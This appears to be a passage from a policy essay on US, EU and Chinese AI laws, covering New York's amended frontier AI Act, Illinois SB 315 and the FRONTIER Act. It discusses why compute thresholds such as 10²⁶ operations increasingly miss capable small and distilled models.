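Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers change it, and signed the changes on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amended Act drops the distillation clause, the cost test, the annual audit and the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* reports that the original law took effect on 19 March, so the distillation clause may have applied for about a week.

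The new text, in New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies California's definition of a frontier model almost word for word and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Companies benefit from having similar rules in both states, but New York dropped the only provision in these laws written specifically for smaller models made from larger ones.

### Illinois and the federal government

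Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315, which uses the 10²⁶ threshold. According to Latham & Watkins, it is the first US law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits change nothing for small models. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* confirms that most of the obligations fall on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the law's definitions as close to California's and New York's, which suggests that Illinois has no distillation clause either.

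A Utah bill with the same two numbers passed a state House committee without dissent, but died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

At the federal level, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 set reporting requirements for developers of advanced models and called for a study of models with widely available weights. In that study, the NTIA treated models with fewer than 10 billion parameters as outside the order's definition. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, as Özcan and colleagues note. The revocation made little difference for most small models, because the order's main duties had not applied to them.

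Congress has not replaced it. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House in July 2026, would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its first version would also have stopped states from placing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, now proposes to let more protective state laws stand.

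That change could matter a lot for small models. The first version would have regulated only the largest models while limiting what states could require of AI developers in general. A state might then have been unable to require incident reports about small open models, even though no federal law required them. Under Trahan's proposal, such a state law would be more likely to survive, though someone would still have to decide what counts as more protective.

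### Laws that apply to models of any size

A person who uses a small model to commit fraud is still guilty of fraud. The duties in New York's amended Act add to those in other laws, so a model below the Act's threshold is still subject to those other laws. The FRONTIER Act would also preserve generally applicable law, state rules for people who use AI systems, and protections for minors, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

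Many EU rules depend on what an AI system does. A company that sells software for screening job applicants will have to meet the rules for high-risk systems whether the software runs on a 3-billion-parameter model or a 300-billion-parameter one. In July 2026, the EU postponed those rules from August 2026 to December 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring, education and credit. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) explains that the same amendment did not delay the duties for general-purpose models and gave the EU's AI Office more power to investigate and fine companies.

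It also introduced a ban that applies regardless of compute. From 2 December 2026, companies may not sell or supply AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* reports that providers must build in adequate technical safeguards against such material, and that the ban also covers people who use AI systems to make it. The ban addresses the best-documented misuse of open models, which involves image generators. It may be difficult to apply to downloadable models, because someone may soon alter a copy to remove safeguards that were adequate at release.

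China's 2023 rules on generative AI services also cover both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues describe the rules as mainly concerned with content control, intellectual property and users' rights, and less with the special problems of advanced AI.

Developers can add their own restrictions through licences, but these are hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues give the example of Meta's open models, which people allegedly used for Chinese military purposes even though the licence prohibited it. Many small models come with the Apache 2.0 licence, which doesn't restrict what people use them for.

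General law works best when there is someone to hold responsible. If a bank's chatbot misleads a customer, the customer can complain to the bank, and a regulator can inspect the system. If someone runs a model on their own laptop to write scam messages, the police first have to find that person, and no company has a record of the conversation. The police can still trace the money or the messages, as they did before language models existed. But if misuse could kill many people, punishing the offender afterward is a poor substitute for testing the model beforehand.

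### Why lawmakers use compute

A threshold has to let developers determine which rules apply before they release a model, and preferably before they train it. They can estimate compute from their plans, but they can't know a model's test scores until it exists. California made early determination an explicit aim in SB 53. When officials review the law's definitions, they must consider how early developers can tell whether it covers them, how simple that is to determine and whether outsiders can check it.

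Compute is also a better guide than the number of parameters, which would rank GPT-3 far above the newer and mostly better Llama 3 8B.

Exempting small models also helps small developers. A student who publishes a 1-billion-parameter model could not run tests like those OpenAI ran on gpt-oss. Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models in July 2025, according to Özcan and colleagues. There are too few specialists to study each one in depth, so lawmakers need some way to exempt most models.

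Large models also seem to manage the hardest dangerous tasks before small models do, as Anthropic's hacking tests of GLM-5.3 suggest. If regulators have time for only a few models, it makes sense to start with those most likely to develop a new dangerous ability first.

### Why a fixed threshold misses more over time

The main difficulty is that developers keep getting more from the same compute. Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year. If that continued, an ability that now takes 10²⁶ operations would take 1.8 × 10²⁴, the amount in the 8.2-billion-parameter example, in about two years and three months. An ability that now takes 10²⁵ operations would reach that amount in about a year.

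This calculation probably overstates how dangerous small models will be. The sixfold estimate describes general ability without holding model size fixed, and small models have barely improved at recalling facts. But even if the real delay were twice as long, by 2030 a threshold written in 2025 would miss some models it was meant to cover.

A developer's training compute total also excludes what users do afterwards to get better results, such as letting a model reason for longer or search the web. A compute threshold doesn't measure how many people can run a model either.

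Distillation also weakens the link between compute and ability, because the compute spent on the larger model doesn't count towards the smaller one. New York's original clause was meant to address this. Lawmakers could instead count part of the larger model's compute, but they would have to specify how much, and to treat a model that learned from a few thousand worked answers differently from one that learned from trillions of tokens.

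Newsom made a broader form of this objection in 2024, when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier California bill on large models. He warned that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53, which also leaves small models out. The two decisions are easier to reconcile because SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. Since it isn't presented as making AI safe, it is less likely to mislead the public about the models it omits, though it also provides less protection.

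### A first filter or a finding of safety?

Most of these objections apply when a developer treats a model as safe because it falls below 10²⁶ operations. That assumes every model below the threshold is safe, and nobody has tested enough small models to support the assumption. A regulator can still use the threshold to decide which models to examine first, because it then only has to be a reasonable guide to priorities, and missing a few models is tolerable as long as someone is looking out for them.

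The laws support only the first reading. California's lawmakers wrote in SB 53 that models "behind the frontier" may in future "pose significant catastrophic risk", and that the state might then need further legislation. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has high-impact capabilities, but the Commission can also designate models below that threshold, because the law doesn't presume that they lack such capabilities.

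The NTIA came closer to the second reading, perhaps without meaning to. It counted a risk as marginal only if it exceeded the risk from other technologies and from models outside the definition, which put small models in the baseline. If small models became able to help with some crime, large models would be judged to add less risk, and nobody using this method would ask whether the small models had become too dangerous. The NTIA did warn that the existence of one unsafe model doesn't make it wise to publish another.

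SB 53's threshold also needs to be reviewed for models it misses. The most direct opportunity to correct it comes when California's Department of Technology recommends any changes to the law's definitions, which it must do by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. However, under the law, the department should keep the definition of a frontier model focused on models "at the frontier", so if the largest models keep growing, the natural change is to raise the threshold. That would keep the law's burden on the leading companies but leave out more models below the frontier, including some that match today's frontier models.

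The disclosures also won't tell officials much about small models, since developers don't have to assess them or report incidents involving them. The department could learn more from outside research, and a legislature could require much more without burdening every student who publishes a model. For instance, it could require companies that already train frontier models to run automated tests, with safeguards removed, on the small models they publish. Google and Meta have the staff and computers to do this. A start-up that trains only small models would still be exempt, so the government would need to test some popular small models itself.
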